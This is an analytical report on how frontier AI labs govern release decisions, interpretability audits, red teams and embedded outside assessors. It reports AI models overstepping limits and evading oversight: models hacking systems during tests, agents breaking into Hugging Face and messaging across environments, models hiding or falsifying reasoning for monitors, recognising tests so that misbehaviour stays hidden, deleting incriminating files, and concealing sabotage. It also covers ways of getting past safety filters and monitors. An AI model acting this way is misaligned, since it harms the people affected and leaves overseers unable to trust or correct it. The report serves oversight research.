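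The two groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately, because they shared and discussed their findings along the way. AISI also ran its simulations with Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic first released, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. An error in either could have affected AISI's results, though it is hard to see how it would have produced the main finding.

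Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' better behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from that of the models' growing ability to recognise tests. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment. The newer Claude models wrote this much more often, and they attacked rarely or never.

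This is the only point on which Anthropic's account favours Anthropic, and it concerns the models the company is now selling. We would expect this if employment biased the interpretation of ambiguous evidence, but also if Anthropic knew something about its training that AISI didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues' own explanation is that training favours finishing the task, but they admit that their evidence for it is fairly indirect and that they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the models.

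AISI has a reputation to protect too. It had given the models internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, and some of the exercises contained mistakes. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for several runs prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. In August AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The October report mentions the importance of secure test environments only briefly and concentrates on what was wrong with the models. Anthropic mentions the open internet connection and the missing safeguards in the opening paragraph of its account. In its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely. Both accounts seem accurate on these points,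 but each organisation is more forthcoming about the other's part in the incident than about its own.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8 when it released the model. But when AISI later ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the July one, Mythos 5 attempted the last step of the attack in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted it in 32%, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

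The gap doesn't show that Anthropic softened its verdict. Its assessment covered many kinds of behaviour, while AISI built its test around a failure it already knew about. Opus 4.8 may also be less well behaved than 8% suggests, because it often ran out of room to continue and mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. Anthropic's pre-release assessment had found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit, and its interpretability work indicated that the model represented these actions as wrong while taking them. So the in-house researchers had published a warning of roughly the right kind, but they had not measured how often this behaviour would lead to an attack like this one. Their work fell short in what they studied more than in what they were willing to report.

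Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on what the models wrote and note that they had no clear way to verify it. A more direct test of the disputed explanation would be to suppress the newer models' representation of being tested, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the models still behaved well, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger. But Anthropic decides who may run that experiment, and it would benefit if the result supported its explanation.

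## How do internal findings reach the decision to release a model?

At the big labs, a few senior people decide whether to release a model, and interpretability findings usually reach them in documents that other staff help to write. Even an accurate, unbiased finding has no effect on the release if those people never read it, or read it and go ahead anyway.

### At Anthropic, two people decide

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out Anthropic's procedure. The policy took effect on 8 July and, according to Anthropic (2026), was still current on 2 December. The main safety document under the policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

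Subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the internal comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

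So the board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. There is one exception. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI companies together are imposing a high risk on the world, but argues that its own model adds little because competitors sell similar ones. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Presumably the two executives judge how large a role it played, which gives them some say over whether they need that approval.

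Anthropic must also arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust asks for one. The Trust gained this power in April 2026, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Even without a request, outside review is required if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out something important. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version of the policy, calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

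An interpretability result can enter this process at the drafting stage, because the report must include alignment evaluations of the models it covers. But the procedure doesn't require any particular response to any particular result. If researchers found that a model secretly recognised most of its tests as tests, no rule would delay the launch until someone had explained it. Anthropic does plan alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for models that could automate AI research. This commits the company to doing the research, but doesn't require it to act on the results.

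### OpenAI's committee can stop a release

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, has described how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group determines which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, can then require further safeguards or stop the release.

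The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that people outside management can hold up a leading lab's models. But OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee delayed models, and interpretability findings may have played no part.

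Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly. Its members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have staff of their own. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. The Preparedness Framework was out of date. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, and it contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. When OpenAI decided that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, staff had to devise the safeguards as they went along. In August, OpenAI promised to update the framework.

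A committee also can't act on a warning it doesn't receive. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff had noticed signs of trouble. In May, one team saw agents from separate test environments exchanging messages, but nobody understood what this meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this.

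The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that could review and approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Google has since moved its responsibility team to global affairs, and it is unclear whether the councils still have the same members and powers.

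| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk assessment | Subject-matter experts | Safety staff | Unclear |
| Who reviews it | Other employees, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Unclear; councils could approve the response to a danger |
| Who can overrule them | The board and the Trust must consent in one special case | Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |

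### One finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-documented example of an interpretability finding made before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes a white-box audit, which the company believed was the first done on a leading language model before release. Nanda and colleagues credit the central experiment to Lindsey's interpretability team.

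The researchers compared the final model with a checkpoint from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one checkpoint and confirmed that it also worked on others. Then they ranked its features by how much their activity had grown between the early checkpoint and the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. In one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the features could not simply have reflected suspicions the model had already written down.

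A second method exaggerated the differences between two versions of the model. Language models give every possible next word a score, and the researchers combined the scores like this:

amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

When α is 0, the result is the final model. When α is 1, a word that scores 2 in the final model and 1 in the earlier one scores 3. When the researchers amplified the differences from the older Claude Sonnet 4, the model's output mentioned being in a test more often, and often earlier. The tendency therefore seemed present even in some cases where the final model was unlikely to mention a test.

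The researchers then suppressed the signal by pushing the model's activations away from 14 directions, one at a time. They chose directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness, including the four features that had grown during training.

| Test | Model said it might be a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with the signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
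| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the logging system was down for maintenance and the model could delete files that incriminated it. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed one direction, it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files.

Nanda and colleagues warned that an intervention like this might cause misbehaviour simply by disturbing the model. Anthropic checked for this by pushing the model along ten random features with the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. That makes general disturbance a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Unusually, the model deleted the files without reasoning about them first, and Anthropic concedes that the intervention may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat.

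### What the release decision did with it

Anthropic drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from these results. Even with the signal suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. In the invented scenarios, the two models differed by only two or three cases out of 100, too few to show that Sonnet 4.5 was better, but the 40% figure for sabotage is stronger evidence.

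The comparison may be slightly unfair to the newer model. The researchers suppressed the signal in Sonnet 4.5 but not in Sonnet 4, which may also have behaved better because it recognised tests. The comparison shows only that the new model was probably no worse than the one it replaced, not that either was safe enough. The invented scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so the original 0% was weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

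The finding had almost no visible effect on the formal release decision. Under the policy then in force, a model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than its predecessors, and Sonnet 4.5 wasn't. Anthropic ran automated tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or attack computers. Because the model did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on many of them, the company gave it the same level of protection as Opus 4.1, ASL-3. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw this decision. Anthropic doesn't mention evaluation awareness anywhere in its account of the decision.

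The finding did affect what Anthropic told readers. The company wrote that evaluation awareness "adds some residual doubt" to several of its results, and it called for more realistic tests. It also wrote that the white-box work had contributed significantly to its understanding of the problem. It had already added a filter that rejected obviously unrealistic messages from its automated auditor, after seeing early signs of evaluation awareness. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

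A finding informs a release decision if the people deciding have to consider it and could decide differently because of it. By that standard, the Sonnet 4.5 finding informed Anthropic's testing and its published opinion of the model, but not the release decision, where it was only reported alongside the evidence that counted. The executives may have discussed it privately, but the policy required an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and a result about how the model behaves when it suspects a test wasn't obviously relevant to that assessment.

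### How the practice developed in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, names the teams involved. Three teams, covering biology, cybersecurity and what Anthropic calls "takeoff intel", evaluated the model's capabilities and wrote a report, which the Alignment Stress-Testing team independently reviewed and criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then received both the report and the criticism, and made the decision. The card does not name the interpretability team as part of this process. That team's results would presumably have reached them through the alignment assessment, or because a reviewer chose to raise them.

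The researchers did bring white-box work closer to the policy's central question by suppressing evaluation awareness again, this time also during LAB-Bench, a test of biology knowledge. If a model's score rises under suppression, it may have been getting answers wrong on purpose. That would matter a great deal to a decision based on capability tests, because deliberate wrong answers could make a model look safe.

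The capability tests were becoming less decisive. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds that Anthropic had used to show that a model could not automate AI research, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it might with better supporting software. Anthropic also found that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and sometimes took risky actions without permission. The company was unusually clear about how these findings affected its decision, writing that none of this "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment".

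In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave white-box work a wider role. The researchers monitored activations across many transcripts from training, looked for the internal causes of reckless actions, and examined cases where the model had covered up wrongdoing. They also looked for signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would score it but not writing those thoughts down.

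The Mythos Preview system card was the first under the third version of Anthropic's policy, which gave interpretability results a clearer route to executives. Earlier versions concentrated on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The new one requires Anthropic to assess overall risk, including the risk from a misaligned model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that risk to be very low but higher than for earlier models. An interpretability result can now change a conclusion that executives have to approve. They still have wide discretion, and Anthropic admits that its judgments of what models can do increasingly depend on opinion rather than clear test results.

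Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite the white-box warning about its reckless actions. It released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*. Because Mythos 5.2 depends less on written reasoning, white-box evidence about it is more valuable, whether or not the executives give that evidence more weight.

### Why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

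Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a lab holding back a finished model. Instead of offering it to the public, Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it, so Anthropic let defenders use the model first.

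Staff could discover these skills by watching what the model did, without examining its activations. If anything, the alignment results favored a wider release, since Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained by almost every measure. Anthropic also states that the policy did not require the limited release, so executives chose to restrict the model, and they did so on evidence unrelated to interpretability. Their willingness to hold back a valuable product is a good sign, but the same discretion would have let them release it widely.

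Alignment evidence mattered more to an earlier decision, which was whether to let Anthropic's own staff use the model. Staff at a lab often use a model long before the public does, and a misaligned model could damage the company's systems. Because Mythos Preview seemed likely to be very capable, Anthropic for the first time arranged a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and employees got an early version on 24 February. A bad result could presumably have kept it from them. Still, a day is very short for interpretability, and the auditors in the sandbagging game got most of their models wrong after far more work.

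Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section on the review process before internal deployment, so the practice seems to have continued after the emergency that prompted it.

### Early checkpoints and the final model

Audits take time, and training continues while the auditors work. They may end up clearing a model that nobody will release.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that auditing only an earlier checkpoint can give a misleading picture of the final model. The earlier checkpoint mentioned tests less often than the final model and misbehaved slightly more. When the researchers suppressed evaluation awareness, its behaviour also changed more than the final model's, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who saw only this checkpoint would have thought the final model worse behaved than it was, and would have underestimated how readily it recognised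 tests.

Even in the finished audit, one analysis covered only the earlier checkpoint. To test whether the suspicious features could predict misbehaviour without intervening on the model, the researchers needed runs in which the model did not say it was in a test, and the final model produced too few. In 1,000 runs of the earlier checkpoint, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, and it is hard to say how far this applies to the released model.

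Anthropic can reasonably use tests of earlier versions of a model to assess dangerous capabilities, because it tests several checkpoints and counts the highest score that any of them achieves. A skill that appears in any checkpoint therefore counts against the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its slowest tests, in which experts worked with the model, on an earlier version. It then used quicker automated tests to check that this version had similar capabilities to the final one.

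The reply is much weaker for honesty and hidden motives. A model may develop a bad habit in the last week of training, and the worst score from the earlier checkpoints won't reflect it. Auditors would have to repeat at least their most important white-box measurements on the version the lab intends to release. This needn't take long once the tools exist. The sparse autoencoder for Sonnet 4.5 worked well on checkpoints it hadn't been trained on, so the researchers didn't have to train a new one each time.

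### Has an interpretability finding ever held up a release?

There seems to be no public case in which a lab delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of an interpretability finding, though labs have done so because of other evidence.

| Evidence | What happened | Was it an interpretability finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic published it, expressed some doubt about its tests and released the model | Yes |
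| Better concealment of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | No effect on the release, by Anthropic's account | No |
| Hacking skills of Mythos Preview | Release to selected partners only | No |
| Critical cyber capabilities of OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI paused some training and testing | No |
| Concerns of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Two formal requests for delay | Unknown |

One reason may be that nobody has yet found anything bad enough to justify delaying a release. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers found no evidence of strategic deception and suspected that recognising a test simply reminded the model of its principles. A delay over that would have been hard to justify when older models already on sale behaved no better.

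Labs can also act more easily on evidence of a capability than on evidence from a model's activations. If a model breaks into a web browser, anyone can see that it did, and executives know roughly what attackers would do with that ability. A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" needs interpretation, and the company's own researchers disagree about how far to trust such labels. An executive can reasonably ask for stronger evidence, but there may be no time to get it before the launch.

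Findings may also have effects that outsiders never see. If interpretability researchers discover a fault early, the training team can fix it and release the model on schedule. Researchers helped in this way when they traced Opus 4.6's wrong-language replies to mistranslated training examples. Fixing a fault is arguably better than delaying a release, but it requires the training team's cooperation, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if the team disagreed with the finding.

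### Staff doubts and a pause

By late 2026, the argument inside the labs had moved from single findings to whether to release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Mills reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. According to these sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

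Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some people with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

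The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most employees at either company think. But the report suggests that worrying results circulate widely inside the labs, even if interpretability researchers didn't produce all of them. The employees seem to doubt the people who make the final decision more than they doubt that bad news reaches them.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier. Anthropic's stated reason was the general pace of development, not a particular finding, so the pause doesn't show that an interpretability result can stop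 a launch.

The pause makes the review before internal use more important, because it applies only to general release and Anthropic's own staff may still use new models in the meantime. For those models, interpretability researchers most need to influence the decision whether to allow internal use, which Anthropic made for Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review.

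## Do internal audits and red teams provide an independent check?

When executives decide whether staff may use an unreleased model, they rely mostly on evidence from people who work for them, and the board relies largely on the executives. Internal auditors are meant to give a board a second source of information, but AI labs have mostly set up red teams, which look for failures in a model by attacking it. A red team can show that a model is dangerous, but it usually has no duty to tell the board whether the company's safety work is effective.

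### Why a board might want its own auditors

Schuett argues that leading AI developers need internal auditors because their boards have trouble judging risk. Non-executive directors work part-time, and executives may tell them only what they want to hear. In companies with both jobs, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. For example, if the risk officer reports that a model passed every test for deception, the head of audit might add that the model could recognise most of the tests.

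Auditors could look for such weaknesses by examining how a lab chose which abilities to test for, and by learning from industry bodies what other developers test. They could attend the meetings where staff discuss results and challenge interpretations that seem too convenient. They could also check whether the lab follows its own safety framework. Schuett worries about compliance because a pause would be extremely costly, so the people applying the framework have a strong reason to find the existing safeguards adequate.

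Employees could also take concerns about a model to the auditors, for example if a research lead threatened to fire them for raising an alarm. The auditors are independent of management but work inside the company, so confidential material wouldn't have to leave it.

Schuett concedes that auditors would slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and auditors who found flaws in its methods might have added weeks or months. Executives can also influence auditors informally, regardless of formal reporting lines. And few people know both frontier AI and auditing, which has traditionally concentrated on finance. This shortage may be the worst problem for interpretability, since an auditor who can't tell a good analysis of activations from a bad one can check little beyond the paperwork.

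In other industries, researchers have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett knew of no leading AI developer with an internal audit function, so there was no direct evidence from AI labs.

### How a lab could set up internal audit

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues outlined a possible design for such a function. Its head would report to the board and could order audits of the model, the technical systems around it, and the company's decision-making.

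Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and the work can delay a launch. Auditing the company's decisions is cheaper and the findings last longer, but a company can have good procedures on paper while its controls fail. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known security holes unpatched until attackers used them.

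The lab would also have to choose between staff auditors and an outside firm. Staff auditors know how the company works and can read sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to assess itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the lab has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell the lab consulting services.

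Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then combined in-house and outside auditors, and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

If staff auditors and specialists share the audit, the lab can show its most sensitive material only to the staff auditors, while the specialists work from written answers and checklists. That may be enough to check who approved a release, but not to check interpretability work, because nobody can judge from a questionnaire whether a researcher has interpreted an activation correctly. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who can't get technical access should state that they offer only limited assurance.

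The best-qualified people to audit an interpretability team are interpretability researchers, and many of them would come from the team itself. Gomez and colleagues therefore call for "cooling-off safeguards", so that auditors don't review controls they recently helped design. They cite a figure that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a one-year wait would cover roughly three releases. Auditors recruited from the team could end up judging tools they had built themselves if the wait were much shorter, and might no longer know the current tools well if it were much longer.

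Audits are also slow by a lab's standards. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. Anthropic allowed 24 hours for its alignment review of Mythos Preview. Auditors could hardly repeat such a review before the decision, but they could examine afterwards whether 24 hours had been enough.

### What the labs have promised

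Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

| Written commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | Microsoft, 50% |
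| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
| People who challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia, 50% |

Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under the company's "independent internal audit", though the researchers couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

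Eight companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored well because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves training and release decisions, so it is unclear whether the job is to challenge those decisions or to make them. OpenAI scored only 50% for challenging management because its leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and practice may be better or worse. Meta and Amazon both got 0% for internal audit, but listed companies normally have internal auditors, so the score probably means that their AI frameworks give those auditors no role. Naver, a South Korean internet company, matched OpenAI on board oversight. OpenAI's committee has asked for delays to releases, and the score can't show whether Naver's board would do the same. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal that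 shares three authors with the study, so a company that manages risk in some other way could lose marks.

Stelling and colleagues seem to have scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 rewrite. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company regularly reviews how it carries out the policy, and about once a year pays a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures. Staff can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets a summary every quarter.

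None of this amounts to internal audit in Schuett's sense. The yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that experts drafted a Risk Report and that two executives approved it without checking whether its interpretability results were correct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a fuller outside review, but according to thezvi it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report.

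In its first published review of its own compliance, in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. Anthropic didn't hide these mistakes, but an independent auditor might have taken the second one more seriously, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

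Judging by its written framework, Google DeepMind has become harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version replaced the three named safety councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". OpenAI had not revised its framework by September 2026, so its 0% score for internal audit presumably still stood.

### What red teams do differently

Anthropic describes the work of its Frontier Red Team as "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them". According to an Anthropic job advert online in March 2026, the team was part of the Policy organisation and its focus for the year was highly autonomous systems that can improve themselves.

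The Frontier Red Team tests whether a model poses a particular danger, whereas an auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises. If the team shows that Claude can break into a power station's computers, it has done its job well, even if nobody has checked whether Anthropic's safeguards against such attacks work.

The Alignment Stress-Testing team is closer to an auditor. Schuett says its mandate is to show by experiment how Anthropic's alignment strategies could fail. The team also criticises the company's written safety arguments. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work, and the team reviewed it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman explains that the team had the same information as the report's writers, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. It disagreed with some of the framing but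 accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic published the team's criticism alongside the report, which is more than most internal auditors could expect. The people who wrote the report didn't accept every point, and chose to publish before settling the disagreements. The review had little power. Anthropic (2025) called it a pilot for a possible accountability process, and the company's policy didn't yet require the report.

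The team has since reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 as well. METR reviewed the same report and received a draft of the team's review while doing so (METR, 2026). This probably helped METR find weak points, but it means the two reviews weren't fully separate.

METR had also accepted the 2025 report's conclusion, but it was harsher about part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Because the two reports differ, this doesn't show that the internal team is too soft. Still, a record of the team disagreeing with a conclusion would be better evidence of its independence than a record of disagreeing with the framing.

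OpenAI's closest equivalent used to be the Preparedness team, whose work it has divided among other teams. The Safety Advisory Group reviews what staff send it and doesn't attack models itself. Schuett, citing a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, describes "assurance evaluations", in which a separate team tests a model before release using prompts that the model's developers can't see. Hiding the prompts has the same advantage as keeping a probe away from the training team.

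| Group | Task | Reports to | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors, as proposed | Test whether the company's controls work | The board | Can go over executives' heads, but has no veto |
| Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Find out what models can do and warn others | A co-founder, the Head of Public Benefit | Can influence officials and the public; formal power unclear |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Attack alignment methods and criticise safety arguments | Unclear | Its criticism reaches the two executives who decide |
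| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Judge dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Company leadership | Advises; leaders can act without it |
| Google DeepMind's separate testers | Test models with hidden prompts | Unclear | Unclear |

### Anthropic's red-teaming system against its bug bounties

Anthropic runs bug bounty programs that pay outsiders for finding ways past its safety filters. Early in 2026, it set itself the goal of building a red-teaming method of its own that would outperform "the collective contributions from the hundreds of participants" in these programs. In October, it announced that it had succeeded, ahead of its deadline of 1 January 2027.

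The comparison used the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic ran bounties on these filters between 20 April and 11 September, then compared the results with those of an automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

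That is a large margin, and a test that takes two days can fit into a release schedule. The 24 pairings are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because each question appears three times. Anthropic's system could also beat the best submission on every question and still find less than all the participants together, since several weaker submissions might each reveal a different problem. Anthropic addressed this by judging that its system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and then removed the goal from its list.

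Anthropic itself set the goal, built the system and judged the result a success. It has promised a fuller account, which may answer some of these doubts. An outside judge could have compared the two sets of findings without knowing which came from people, probably at little cost compared with running the bounties.

A red team that attacks the filters also can't notice that somebody has switched them off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, using Anthropic's figures. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so anyone looking later for conversations that should have raised an alarm had to go back to the raw transcripts.

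An auditor might have found this by listing every route to the model and asking for proof that the filters ran on each one. That takes much less ingenuity than attacking a filter, and a team that people join to study dangerous AI may not think to do it.

### Who checks the interpretability team?

No lab seems to have a group dedicated to checking its interpretability team's work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team comes closest, because it reviews safety arguments that may rest partly on interpretability results. But it could review such an argument thoroughly and still accept the interpretability team's reading of the activations without checking it.

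In its policy, Anthropic promises alignment assessments for models that could automate AI research, and says these will include "adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods". Treutlein and colleagues ran a test of this kind, a game with hidden saboteurs, but the saboteurs could be found without interpretability.

Anthropic relies more on interpretability than it used to. In its October update, it reported that all its recent system cards contained interpretability evidence. It also admitted that it had red-teamed its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, though it had done some of this work with models that researchers had deliberately given faults. It has now retired the goal that covered this work while it considers which goals would be most useful.

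A checker could, for example, ask how the researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 audit chose the 14 directions they suppressed, whether they had tried others and left them out, and why they stopped at ten random controls. The checker could then repeat a few randomly chosen experiments on the released model.

One or two skilled people could probably provide an independent check on each major model if they had the weights and enough computing power and could report directly to the board. A lab would struggle to find them, because its own researchers would have to go through a waiting period first and few outsiders have worked with the internals of a closed model.

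## Do outside researchers placed inside a lab solve the problem?

Labs can give outsiders experience with closed models by letting some of them work inside the lab. These embedded assessors work for an outside organisation but have access to material the lab doesn't publish. This arrangement could combine the strengths of the two imaginary teams described at the start, since an assessor could open checkpoints and question engineers without depending on the lab for a salary.

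Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in 2026 to place outside researchers inside their labs. So far, assessors have had more access than outsiders used to get but much less than employees have. The one group that OpenAI brought in specifically to study its models' internals will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### How the idea took hold

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI lab in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider with an ordinary account could not have looked for it.

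METR also ran a broader exercise that winter, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

The idea of placing outside researchers inside labs became urgent in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but an embedded evaluator might have missed it too, since OpenAI's own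 staff saw agents exchanging messages in May and didn't understand what they were seeing.

The investigation afterwards showed how little researchers can do in six days on site. METR and Redwood Research had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

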